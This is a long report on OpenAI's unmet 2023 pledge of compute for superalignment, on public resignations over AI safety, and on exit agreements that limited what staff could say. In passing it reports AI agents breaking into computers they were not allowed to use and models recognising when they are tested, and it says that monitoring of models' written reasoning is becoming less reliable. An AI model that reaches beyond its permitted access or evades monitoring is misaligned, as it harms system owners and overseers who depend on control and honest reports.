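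OpenAI set a demanding standard for success, which included giving the machine learning and safety community enough evidence to convince it that the problem was solved. Leike told Filan that a company's own confidence was not enough, because it is easy to believe "things that you're incentivized to be convinced of", and that he also wanted independent auditors. But OpenAI didn't say who belonged to the community or how many of its members had to agree. Specialists' risk estimates differ so widely that some would probably have remained unconvinced by any result.

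Leike also said the team should know which techniques to use by mid-2025 and have mostly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026. If AI models were not good enough by then, the project could take longer, which he thought acceptable because the danger would be further off too. If the models were good enough but the alignment work had failed, he said, OpenAI would have to tell the public.

### What 20% of the compute could mean

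Leike said "compute secured to date" covered everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had ordered. That definition fixes the starting amount but not how much of it the work would get each year. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody ever explained whether the pledge meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or a tiny share at first and most of it in the fourth year.

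Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year, and the company's total then doubled annually. Over four years it would have 1,500 units. These figures are invented, but they show how far apart the readings are:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
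| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading gives alignment 15 times as much computing power as the least generous. The wording "secured to date" seems to rule out the reading in the first row, but a casual reader could easily have understood it that way. The South China Morning Post described the project in its headline as consuming a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. When Filan asked whether the proportion would hold as OpenAI acquired more computing power, Leike said it depended on how things went. He thought the team might need much less than the pledged amount, or might have to ask for more.

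OpenAI also didn't make clear who would get the compute. It pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, though it called the new team its main bet in basic research.

### What the team received and what it published

In May 2024, about six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that, on any of these readings, it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said its quarterly compute budget was far smaller and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Five of them said the problem worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had struggled from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

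The sources had some interest in blaming the lack of compute, since it would excuse the team for not achieving more. But they also took a risk by talking, and said they feared losing their jobs or shares. Their six accounts are probably not independent, because colleagues on a small team would have heard about the same refusals. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, did speak on the record, telling a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. A brief summary by daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of compute at 1–2%.

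If the 1–2% figure is right, OpenAI was well behind under the first three readings in the table. Under the fourth, it had not yet broken its promise, because nearly all the compute was due in the final year. If a pledge can be read this way, outsiders can check almost nothing until its term is nearly over.

In a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to honour the pledge and, if it was not honouring it, what share of its compute went to safety research. That summer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reported. The company added in its letter that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team.

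The reply is right that OpenAI promised the compute to a problem rather than a team. But the problem was aligning superintelligence, and in the 2023 announcement OpenAI described this work as additional to its efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Leike told Filan that training and improving those models had become a project of more than a hundred people. If OpenAI could count that work too, it might meet the 20% pledge without doing any extra research on aligning superintelligence.

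The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on weak-to-strong generalization, which concerns what happens when people supervise a model smarter than they are. In the experiments, a small model took the place of the people. It labelled training examples, with some mistakes, and a much larger model learned from the labels. The larger model was more accurate than the small one, but less accurate than it would have been with correct labels. Kahn describes this as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, which overstates the result, since the stronger model had no aims of its own to hide. One of his sources said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

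After Leike resigned, OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Some of the research continued, and papers on AI critics and on the inner workings of models appeared that summer. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. There is a reasonable case for this, since Leike himself had told Filan that he valued working close to other teams because it showed whether his methods helped with real models. But once the researchers were spread around the company, there was no longer a separate budget to compare with the pledge.

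### What a public deadline does for a company

The 2023 announcement was partly a job advertisement. In it, OpenAI asked successful machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields, and called alignment "a tractable machine learning problem". A four-year goal helps with recruiting because few people want to join a project that its leaders expect to fail. Leike told Wiblin that the announcement had shown OpenAI was serious, and that machine learning researchers had become much more interested in the field. He attributed some of that interest to ChatGPT's success, so it is hard to say how much the deadline contributed.

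A deadline can also reassure the public. OpenAI had just said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and a plan to solve the alignment problem by 2027 made the company's own attempt to build superintelligence look less reckless. Some readers weren't satisfied, including the startup founder Liron Shapira, who responded with an opinion piece titled *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

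A team can cite a public promise when it asks its company for chips. Leike said the 20% commitment assured his team that there would be compute for its strategy. But the commitment seems to have given the team little leverage. Kahn's sources thought that only Sutskever had the standing to argue successfully for the team's share, and he never returned to work after the attempt to remove Altman.

OpenAI gave up almost nothing when it set the deadline. Devoting a fifth of its chips to alignment would have been credible evidence of commitment because it was expensive, but the promise alone was not. The promise caused the company some trouble later, when reporters and senators asked about it. OpenAI still avoided the most serious consequence Leike had mentioned, a public admission that it had missed the goal, because it dissolved the team three years before the deadline and the people who had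 promised to report a failure no longer worked there.

A deadline can also give a company a reason to declare success too early. OpenAI's standard for "solved" offered some protection against that, because outsiders would have had to agree.

### Sincere or for show?

OpenAI may have been sincere about the goal and then given the team too few resources to pursue it. A company that only wanted publicity did not need to assign its chief scientist to the team, or to define success in a way that made it easy for outsiders to say it had failed. Leike also described milestones that he could have missed, and he kept asking for compute in private.

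Other facts fit better with the interpretation that the promise was publicity. OpenAI announced a striking number without settling how to calculate it, refused the team's requests and ended the project within a year. It then restated the promise in terms easier to meet.

These readings are compatible if they apply to different people. The team's leaders apparently meant what they said, but they didn't control the chips. The executives who did may have meant it in July 2023 and later changed their minds, or may never have planned how to keep the promise. Knowing when the shortage began would help decide between these. If it began only after the board crisis, a falling-out or a change of priorities could explain it. If the one dissenting source is right that it was there from the start, it seems more likely that nobody had worked out how to keep the promise. OpenAI's internal budgets for late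 2023 would probably settle the question.

A more innocent explanation is that a team of 20 to 30 people couldn't have used so much computing power well. Leike said in July 2023 that the team still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use it wisely. This could explain a slow start, but not why executives kept turning down specific requests from a team that was far below its promised share.

The episode is good evidence that a safety team's sincerity doesn't guarantee that its employer will fund the plan. It doesn't show whether the plan would have worked, because nobody tried it with the promised compute. It also doesn't show how often AI companies break such promises, since this pledge became famous because it went wrong and few reporters investigate pledges that companies keep. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to list companies' safety pledges when they are made and check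 all of them later.

### Later teams and new dates

OpenAI's alignment work continued under other leaders, but two of them soon left. John Schulman, the co-founder who led alignment, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, the safety lead, left that November, according to Obsolete.

In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded a team called Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Despite its name, the team was probably not a successor to Superalignment. Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, so its closure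 is weak evidence about technical alignment research.

OpenAI's decision to disband its Preparedness team in August 2026 matters more, because that team examined models for catastrophic risks. Fame Systems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that the team's duties went to existing departments.

OpenAI still plans to have AI help solve alignment, but its public target dates are now for AI capabilities. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a more advanced automated researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has reached the first goal and is making strong progress towards the second. The company notes that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, but it gives no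 date for solving alignment and says it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely.

In 2023 Leike divided the work of his future automated researcher into ordinary machine learning, such as writing code and running experiments, and deciding what alignment research to do. He expected AI to master the ordinary machine learning work anyway, so he wanted his team to concentrate on automating the decisions about research. OpenAI's figures for 2026 fit his expectation about machine learning work. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for each day of human work, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

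The central research question is also still open. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls generalization, or how a model behaves in situations unlike its training, the fundamental challenge of alignment. He says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of it and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by monitoring the reasoning they write out before they answer, which he reports is becoming less reliable. He sees meaningful progress and considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

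In 2023 OpenAI promised to convince outsiders, but it judged by its own measurements that it had reached the research intern goal. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) asks for something closer to the 2023 standard, with the world judging developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

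## Public resignations over safety

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the same team at OpenAI and left in the same week of May 2024, but they gave the public opposite impressions of the company. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time.

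The statements don't quite contradict each other, because Leike was describing how OpenAI had behaved and Sutskever was predicting how things would turn out. They had also seen different things, since Sutskever had not returned to work after the attempt to remove Sam Altman, while Leike had spent those months asking for computing power and mostly not getting it. Politeness and the exit agreements OpenAI used at the time may have shaped Sutskever's wording. A month later he co-founded a company whose only planned product was safe superintelligence. This is slightly hard to reconcile with full confidence in OpenAI, though people start rival companies for many reasons.

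### Seven departures compared

| Date | Person, employer and role | What they said | Kind of claim | What they gave up | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, chief scientist | Confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI | Future alignment | A senior post at a company he co-founded | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI, head of alignment | Safety had lost out to products | Company conduct | Leadership of the alignment team | Anthropic |
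| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, OpenAI, senior adviser on AGI readiness | No frontier developer was ready for AGI, and neither was the world | Preparedness in general, including future alignment | An advisory post with an inside view | Independent policy research |
| January 2025 | Steven Adler, OpenAI, safety researcher | No lab had solved alignment, and racing made a timely solution less likely | Future alignment | His job, about two months before he spoke | Independent writing |
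| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, head of safeguards research | The world was in peril from several connected crises | Mostly none of the three; partly company conduct | Leadership of his research team | Planned to study poetry |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT would tempt OpenAI to exploit its users | Company conduct, unrelated to alignment | A research job | Writing and a Harvard fellowship |
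| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, pretraining researcher | Both companies were racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives | Company conduct and future alignment | His job, and shares due to start vesting in two months | Left the industry |

Everyone in the table also gave up a salary and any unvested shares, which were not yet theirs to keep. The table is far from complete. Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind and Robinson from OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its exit agreement. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

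Several of these people were mainly worried about something other than alignment. Hitzig, an economist, resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that selling advertisements would give OpenAI a growing incentive to manipulate people using what they had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, though she did not object to advertising itself. She could be completely right about this even if alignment was going well.

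Sharma named AI as only one of the dangers facing the world. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in society at large. This complaint about pressure inside the company is hard to check because he gave no example of a safety measure that Anthropic had dropped.

Brundage thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree that nobody was ready for AGI. He left partly to be less biased. He found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working there, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. His account, like Karnofsky's of the pressure at Anthropic, is insider testimony that where people work affects their judgement.

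Adler's warning was the closest to Coxon's. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He argued that even if one developer wants to be careful, its rivals can cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to go faster.

### Coxon's argument about competition

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

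Coxon asked why people would build something they thought could kill everyone, and gave a different answer for each employer. He said many staff at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. Staff at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build it first. Amodei founded Anthropic on a similar argument, and Coxon resigned because he rejected it. He called joining the race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be able to launch. He thought anyone trying to solve alignment at top speed would need extraordinary confidence that no better course was available.

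He believed a better course might be available. He was optimistic about coordination in general, and he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies to slow down more viable. He was less sure that a global race could be prevented, and said this might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Much of the disagreement between Coxon and Anthropic is therefore about whether rivals can be persuaded to stop, rather than how dangerous AI is. In his thread, Coxon says little about how to win over foreign governments, which is the hardest part of his case, and gives no technical argument that alignment will fail.

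The next day, in an interview with Mills, he narrowed the accusation. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would come later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. He also said that Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this could help people justify pressing ahead.

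This admission undercuts his first post if acting irresponsibly means breaking safety rules, but not if it means taking part in the race at all. The admission also makes him more believable, since someone who only wanted to damage Anthropic would have had no reason to volunteer it.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) separates what Coxon was in a position to know from what he wasn't. After three years inside the two companies, Coxon can presumably report how people there tend to think, but Marcus considers how an AI would kill everyone to be outside his expertise. Whether alignment research is on track falls somewhere in between. Coxon worked with the models every day and told Mills that their awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact", but he did not work on alignment.

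### What Hubinger agreed with

Within hours, Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, replied publicly. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that people at the company really believed AI could kill all humans. He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to".

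People soon read more into Hubinger's reply than he had written. The exchange, which Marcus reproduces, shows that he was answering one post, in which Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. "Correct here" expressed agreement with that post, not with the accusation that neither company is acting responsibly. The phrase "trying its best" suggests that Hubinger rejects that accusation, at least for his own employer.

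"Not clearly on track" could also mean that Anthropic is on track but nobody can tell. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) turned this into the stronger claim that Anthropic is not on a path to finding a plan. *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026) attributed the figure of more than 10% to Coxon as well, but Coxon's thread contains no number. Coxon and Hubinger also wrote about different periods, the end of the decade and the next ten years respectively.

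Anthropic has a plan in a loose sense, since Leike hopes to hand the remaining research to AI. Hubinger presumably meant that nobody has a method they can expect to work on a superintelligence. This is consistent with his November 2025 description of alignment as a hard, unsolved problem. The September statement was new mainly because it was blunt, gave a number for the risk of extinction and reached tens of millions of people.

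Samuel Marks, a second current employee, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks said researchers had methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but no reliable way to align them.

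Marks also said that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. If so, that would be evidence against the theory that shares make people optimistic, because senior staff usually hold the most shares. It would fit the idea that people worry more as they learn more. But Anthropic's senior staff include people who joined early because they were already worried, so selection could produce the same pattern.

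### Why agreement from a serving employee is different evidence

People who resign in protest are nearly always critical, so a listener learns little from the fact that one of them is. Hubinger was in the position of the safety lead in the earlier invented example, whose "not on track" was stronger evidence than a critic's because it was less expected. Anyone who had read Hubinger's earlier essays should learn less from what he said, since they already knew he was worried.

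Hubinger also still has access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal test results, and colleagues can contradict him if he misdescribes them. Coxon's knowledge will soon be out of date.

One advantage of a resignation as evidence is that the person gives something up. Hubinger kept his job, which showed that he thinks working at Anthropic is better than leaving, even with a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Someone who quotes him in support of Coxon's decision to resign has to explain why Hubinger didn't resign too.

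Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is strongest as evidence for Coxon's claim about what insiders believe. Hubinger knows his own beliefs, so his post is strong evidence of what at least one senior person thinks. It is much weaker evidence that AI may kill everyone. He and Coxon worked at the same company, heard many of the same arguments and may have seen the same results, so their forecasts are not independent. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and says Coxon was breathing the fumes of that factory. The remark is insulting, but it reflects a reasonable worry that people who spend every day together can talk each other into a belief.

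Hubinger's post looks like a statement against interest, at least for his employer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* describes his warning as a potential complication. Nolan reported that the company was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It listed on 19 November at $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The post didn't stop investors from buying, but the later date and lower valuation don't show whether it cost Anthropic anything, because share sales are delayed and valuations change for many reasons.

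Hubinger's own interests are mixed, because a verdict like "not clearly on track" also helps a safety team get resources. But he had been saying similar things for years before any share sale was expected.

### What Coxon gave up, and what he may have gained

Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees must stay for six before any of their shares vest. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had stayed two more months, he would have received his first shares shortly before the company went public, and he could then have published the same seven posts.

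The length of Coxon's stay at Anthropic is disputed. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) found figures ranging from six weeks to four months. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) cites a report that he joined in July, which would make his stay ten weeks at most. Marcus says that people trying to discredit Coxon spread lies about how long he stayed, possibly based on an inaccurate AI-generated profile. On all of these accounts, he left before anything vested. But a shorter stay would mean that he was further from receiving his first shares and had seen less of the company.

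He also still owns shares in OpenAI. Those shares would probably lose value if governments adopted the temporary ban he suggested, so on this point he is arguing against his own financial interest. However, he had already earned three years of pay from frontier developers, which makes it much easier to leave a job.

The audience may have been worth more to Coxon than the shares. By 13 September his first post had 169 million views, by paddo's count, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk, which the companies' chief executives then added to by calling for a slowdown. Coxon can't have counted on all this when he resigned, but he did prepare for publicity, since the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive article quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared.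 Fame is also useful for the work he had in mind. According to Goertzel, he told TIME that he hoped to explain the next few years of AI to the public, much as the AI Futures Project does.

The obvious choice for someone who cared only about fame would have been to wait for the shares, so Coxon's decision to resign before then counts in favour of his sincerity. But the summer's break-ins were still in the news in September, and an ambitious person might have worried that he would get less attention if he waited. The resignation is fairly good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, and weaker evidence that he was right.

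Goertzel, who works on building AGI himself, thinks Coxon was worried about AI long before he worked on it and joined the companies to change them. In his view, the usual story has the order of events backwards. He bases this on Coxon's background, saying that Coxon was a fellow at a London college for political technology in 2021 and received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that funds work on long-term risks. Goertzel concedes that the amount of the scholarship is "online gossip".

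If Goertzel is right about the early views, this is a case of selection, and the resignation is poor evidence that something inside OpenAI or Anthropic turned an unworried engineer into a worried one. But neither those views nor the planning of a press campaign would show that Coxon misreported what his colleagues told him. As paddo points out, the people who backed up his account were still working for the companies he named.

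The sacrifice is less obvious in some of the other departures. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and could continue the same research there, and Anthropic is a rival that benefits when people think badly of OpenAI. Sutskever started his own company. These moves don't make either man insincere, but whether a resignation was a sacrifice depends partly on what the person did next.

### How many resignations to expect anyway

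A large company will have public resignations over safety even when things are going well. Suppose it has 1,000 staff who decide independently, each with a 0.2% chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.998^1,000, or about 14%, so at least one person will resign in about 86% of years, and the average is two resignations a year. With 5,000 staff and the same rate, a year without a public resignation would be extremely rare.

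A single resignation reveals little about whether alignment is on track, as an example with invented numbers helps to show. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 0.2% chance of resigning over safety in a given year if alignment is on track, and a 0.3% chance if it isn't. The chance that at least one of them resigns that year is then 86% if alignment is on track and 95% if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that alignment was on track, and then learned only that somebody had resigned, should lower that estimate to 28%.

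An unusually high number of resignations would be more informative. On the same assumptions, six in one year would lower the listener's probability from 0.30 to about 0.09. But that calculation requires that the normal rate is known and that people decide independently, and neither is true. One departure can encourage others, and reporters look harder for a second after a story about the first has done well. Coincidences can also look like a pattern. Sharma and Hitzig went public in the same week of February 2026, but they worked for different companies and had almost unrelated reasons.

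The count of public resignations is also one-sided. People who leave safety jobs because they think alignment is going well have little reason to write a dramatic post about it, and few people would share it if they did.

The strength of a resignation as evidence depends mostly on who leaves and what they could see. Leike knew firsthand how OpenAI's executives had answered his requests, so he was an excellent witness to whether the company was supporting his team. Adler had worked on safety across OpenAI for four years. Coxon knew a lot about how fast models were improving and had heard senior people talk in private. If the person who runs a company's alignment tests resigned and described results the company had hidden, that would be stronger evidence than a dozen general warnings.

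### What the companies and remaining staff replied

In 2024 Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and promised that it would do it. The companies' first official responses to Coxon were more guarded. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, adds that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". None of this answers Coxon's main point, because a company could have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry even if the whole industry were reckless.

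Nolan summarises a more substantial argument that executives at both companies had been making. They said safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models also seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. They admitted the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong. This argument is about today's models, and Coxon and Hubinger could accept all of it without becoming less worried about superintelligence.

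Within days, the leaders sounded much closer to Coxon's position. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". Amodei told CBS News that AI's growth was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and on 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

They still disagreed about what to do. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon didn't think private companies should be making these decisions, but Amodei proposed that Anthropic begin by setting its own pace, with outside evaluators watching. paddo judged that Amodei had given up nothing by agreeing and that his agreement had changed nothing. That was fair in September, but by the end of November Anthropic had delayed its next training run and paused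 the general release of new frontier models.

Most of the staff who stayed said nothing in public, and their silence is hard to interpret. Some presumably think Coxon is wrong about the danger. Others may agree with him but believe careful people do more good by staying, or they may be waiting for their shares to vest. Staff can also object without resigning. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees signed the July letter on slowing down, so for each person in the table, well over a hundred voiced a related worry and kept their jobs.

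The people who stay don't all agree with Hubinger either. Leike, now his colleague at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment looked increasingly solvable. Several break-ins occurred in the eight months between that statement and Hubinger's post, so events may explain some of the difference. Still, the two senior researchers probably share much of their information, and their emphasis differs noticeably.

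### Other conclusions from the same incidents

Coxon cited the break-ins of summer 2026 as one of his reasons for speaking out. Some security experts drew a different lesson. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He wouldn't predict the future, and he said alignment looked much harder to work on than his own field. If the immediate danger is AI agents getting into systems they shouldn't, better security may be a more achievable first step.

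Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at HackerOne, was less reassuring. She said that companies built their defences against human attackers, who get tired, and that a motivated, clever collective of 10,000 agents will eventually find a way in. Both experts work for companies that sell security services, so they have an interest in people seeing the incidents as a security problem. They also know far more than Coxon about how break-ins happen.

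In July, Anthropic described its incidents as failures of operations more than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it focused on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a faulty test setup left a security gap and the models chose to use it. But better security would mainly fix the setup, and a more capable model with the same biased reasoning and recklessness might find a gap that nobody knew about.

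Other critics accept that Coxon is sincere but reject his forecast. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon dismissed the warning. The Observation Deck objects that Coxon mentioned attacks on infrastructure and extinction-level bioweapons without explaining how either would happen, and that he is an expert in neither. It adds that building things requires action in the physical world, where AI can act only through systems that people have designed and allowed it to use. The summer's incidents weaken this last claim, because nobody had allowed those agents into the computers they entered. They don't answer the rest of the objection, because breaking into a computer doesn't show how an AI could kill everyone.

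Marcus makes a related complaint that even if a superintelligence wanted to take over, somebody still has to explain how that would lead to everyone's death. He says he has never seen this done well. Readers can assess this argument for themselves, and they can't answer it by pointing to Coxon's lost shares or Hubinger's job title.

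## Contracts and laws that limit what staff may say

People who leave an AI company without criticising it may be content, or they may have promised to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise not to criticise the company and not to disclose that they had made this promise.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Departing OpenAI staff who signed the agreement promised never to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also accepted liability for any damages if they broke it. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a post that reprints the clauses, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed since 2017.

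OpenAI backed the request by threatening the vested equity (shares already earned) of staff who joined after 2019. When one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI warned him instead that he could be shut out of future chances to sell his shares, according to documents that Vox reviewed. OpenAI is privately held, so staff can't sell their shares on a stock exchange.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly when AGI arrived, left without signing. He stood to lose shares worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, so he seems to have kept the shares. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose them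 when he refused. He could criticise OpenAI, but a separate duty of confidentiality still barred him from revealing what he had seen there.

*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Piper then found his signature on documents that gave the company broad powers over staff equity. He may not have read them closely, but his signature makes it harder to blame the arrangement on an oversight by people below him.

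On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a statement that Quartz reprinted, it also released them from the non-disparagement clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Piper later wrote that Ilya Sutskever had a mutual agreement and that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI, probably did too. If Sutskever did have one, his public confidence in OpenAI is weak evidence of what he thought, because he couldn't safely have expressed the opposite view, though he could have stayed silent.

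The release gave some indication of how much criticism the clause had suppressed. William Saunders, who had answered "no comment" when asked why he resigned that February, criticised OpenAI before a Senate committee later that year. But Piper, who was in touch with many former staff, said the overwhelming majority of those released made no immediate public comment. One explained that the release email had left the secrecy clause in place, so they needed OpenAI's permission even to mention being released. Most of the others presumably had little to say or had other reasons for staying silent.

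### Pressures that remain without the clause

Beth Barnes signed the agreement when she left OpenAI, and went on to work at METR, which tests developers' models. In a comment on the canaries post, she says that fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions. She thinks three other pressures do more to discourage criticism of AI companies:

- **Confidentiality agreements.** These already cover anything a person saw inside the company. A non-disparagement clause adds only a ban on criticism based on public information.
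- **Informal power.** A company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce its rules on them more strictly, or make life harder for their friends who still work there.
- **The wish to be seen as a neutral expert** rather than a campaigner.

The second applies especially to anyone who wants to keep working in AI safety, because a few companies control access to the strongest models and offer many of the jobs.

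Restrictions on selling shares can also keep people financially tied to a company after they leave. Barnes wanted to get rid of her OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest, but she could sell only occasionally, and OpenAI wouldn't let her donate it or give it to a colleague. She pledged 80% of it to charity and sold it when she could. Going public eventually makes shares easier to sell, but companies usually make staff wait some months first. During that time, a worried employee has a direct financial reason not to alarm investors.

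### What other companies say about their agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. In the summer of 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said they had been standard in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity and was removing them, and that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose the clause. A former employee replied that their own agreement had very explicitly forbidden disclosure. Anthropic now promises in its scaling policy that no such clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing that the clause exists.

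In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies whether their agreements contained clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. The institute published their answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they had clauses limiting public disclosure but not reports to managers or regulators. OpenAI added that it used non-disparagement clauses only where they were mutual. Anthropic said it had no such restrictions.

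The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is most critical of Meta over limits on what staff may say. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but according to the index, the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Research that companies delay, soften or withhold

Staff who want to publish research usually need their employer's approval first. The best-known dispute over such approval involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper had arrived for review a day before its deadline and ignored relevant research, including work on reducing the harms it described. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The paper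 came out in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts between Google's management and staff who raised ethical or scientific objections.

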